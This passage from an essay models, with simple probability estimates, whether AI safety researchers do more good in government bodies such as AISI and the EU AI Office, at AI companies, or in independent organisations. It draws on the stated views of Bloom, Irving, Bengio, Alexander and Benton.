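| Starting assumptions | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| Researcher probably loses access | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.0012 |
| Next-best applicant is nearly as good | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| Campaigners make a decision more likely | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.008 |

If the outside work is worth 0.003, the researcher should take the post in the first and last cases and stay outside in the other two. With the starting values of *d* and *i*, the two options are equally good when the chance of being there and heard is 25%. To judge whether a post exceeds that, an applicant could ask how long people in similar posts have stayed, and for a recent example of a decision that changed because of something one of them said.

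How much good a researcher does by taking a post depends heavily on who would otherwise fill it. AISI attracts people who have turned down very large offers from AI companies, so its second choice may be almost as good as its first. The EU AI Office has struggled to fill technical posts, so a post that one researcher turns down may stay empty. By this measure, a good researcher could add more in Brussels even if AISI is the better place to do research.

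Campaigners and insiders also make each other more effective. If campaigners raise the chance of an important decision from 30% to 40%, every insider in the host institution becomes a third more valuable. Campaigners need insiders too, because a minister who suddenly wants to act on AI will turn to whoever in the department understands it. Putting everyone in the field on one side would waste some of their effort.

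Multiplying average chances can mislead, because a researcher needs to be heard when the decision is made, and that moment is unlikely to be typical. Someone at CAISI who had a 50% chance of being heard in a quiet year might have had a much lower chance in 2026, when powerful models made its subject urgent. At AISI the chance may have risen. Researchers should try to guess what their host institution would do in a crisis, because their everyday experience of it may be a poor guide.

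Another assumption in the model is that the researcher can only help. If a tester's presence reassures a minister who ought to be worried, *i* is negative, and a higher chance of being heard makes the result worse.

### Why spread people across several hosts?

Organisations that place researchers, such as Horizon, have to decide how many to send to the same institution. Suppose four researchers each have a 50% chance of keeping their access, and those at the same institution would keep or lose it together, for example in a reorganisation. If all four work at one institution, there is a 50% chance that they all lose access. If they work at four institutions where the risks are independent, that chance falls to one in 16, or about 6%.

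On average two of the four keep their access whether or not they share a host, so spreading them out reduces the risk without increasing the number who remain. It still increases the expected gain if the first researcher in a host adds more than the fourth. Suppose the first raises the chance of a good decision by 0.04, the second by 0.02, the third by 0.01 and the fourth by 0.005. Together in one host, the four add 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.075, or about 0.011. In four separate hosts, each with its own important decision to make, they add 4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.024.

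These figures overstate the benefit of spreading researchers across hosts, because hosts under the same government often drop them at the same time. If there is a 30% chance that a new president shuts safety researchers out of every agency at once, and the rest of the risk is separate for each agency, the chance of losing all four researchers is about 30%, not the 6% it would be if all the risk were separate. To avoid that, some of the four would have to work for another government or in a university.

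A lone researcher in a department may also be easy to ignore. If working alone cuts the chance of being heard from 50% to 10%, four isolated researchers are worth 0.005 in total, less than half as much as a team of four. Two pairs in two hosts would be worth 0.018, if a pair is as likely to be heard as a team. Pairs are probably the better plan for hosts where nobody yet takes the subject seriously. A lone researcher makes more sense where a senior official has asked for one.

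### Bloom and the chance that governments will act

Joseph Bloom, who leads a research team at AISI, considers the value of his team's work separately for the case where governments are willing to act on AI and the case where they aren't. He suspects the first case is less likely. But government researchers matter more in that case, because officials who want to regulate need to know which rules would work, and he thinks Britain could be quite influential. If governments stay unwilling, his team can still make safer choices easier for companies, and can put some pressure on them by showing that a safeguard fails.

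Most of a researcher's expected value can come from an unlikely future. Suppose a researcher at AISI is worth 0.02 if political will is strong, which has a 20% chance, and 0.0025 if it is weak, which has an 80% chance. The expected value is again 0.006, and two-thirds of it comes from the less likely future. Someone who puts the chance of strong will at 5% would get about 0.0034 and might reasonably stay outside.

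Bloom was recruiting for his own team and called his answer quick and personal, which is a reason to discount his optimism about AISI somewhat. The structure of his argument is still useful because it shows what a sceptic would have to dispute. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed, since Burnham wants an international agreement on AI but his government has rejected a ban.

### Irving on independent research

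When Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, where he was chief scientist, he assumed that most of the safety research he would have wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, because companies have the largest models and the fullest access to them. He now calls this assumption "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*.

Irving still thinks some research is easiest at a company, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to a leading model's internals. But people at companies easily come to believe that only this research matters. That belief, along with shared culture and some groupthink, leads their safety teams to try only a fairly narrow range of strategies. Irving doubts that those strategies will be enough and thinks independent organisations might find the ones that work.

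In the model, this raises *o*, the value of what a researcher gives up by joining a government. But Irving is leaving AISI for family reasons and still encourages others to work there.

He also says that some of AISI's work is good because AISI belongs to a government, and some is good simply because AISI is an independent research organisation full of talented people. This complicates the model, because work of the second kind doesn't depend on a minister listening, so a researcher who does it keeps part of their outside value after joining. How much they keep depends on whether the host lets them choose their questions and publish the answers. They could keep a lot at AISI and very little at an intelligence agency.

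### Where does Bengio want people to go?

*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, October 2026) addresses the researchers Bengio had trained and those who had trained on his work. He concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety work there is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

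He directs them to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design, and to "others like us". He also doubts that enough government regulation will arrive in time, so his letter isn't a call for researchers to join governments. If he is right about regulation, *d* is low, and government and company posts are both worth less. He does see a role for governments as funders, since Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

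For a researcher at an AI company, the case for moving depends on how much good their present job does. If Bengio is right that company safety teams do little to slow the race, the researcher loses very little by leaving, and even a modest government post might be an improvement. Benton (2026) similarly says in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. He left to join METR, so he too chose an independent organisation over a government.

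Three weeks after Bengio's letter, the blogger Scott Alexander made the case for staying at AI companies in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). He agrees that a long global pause would offer the best chance of survival and that people should work hard to get one. But if countries fail to agree, he thinks the best remaining plan is for safety-minded companies in the lead to pause together and use that lead for alignment research. This would require good alignment teams, so he objects to telling every safety-minded employee to quit, whatever their role. In his view, a member of such a team gives up a great deal by moving to a ministry, especially if political will stays weak.

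Whether to leave a company and whether to join a government are therefore separate decisions, and well-known researchers can advise public bodies while working elsewhere. Bengio runs a nonprofit and also sits on a scientific board that advises the UN. Irving will keep advising AISI after he leaves. Suppose a part-time adviser has a 20% chance of being heard at the right moment and gives up a tenth of their outside work. If that work is worth 0.003, advising brings a net gain of 0.0021, compared with 0.003 from a full-time post. If it is worth 0.005, advising brings 0.0019 and the full-time post 0.001. The best independent researchers may therefore do more good as advisers than as staff, while someone at the start of a career, whom no panel would invite, has to choose between a staff post and outside work.
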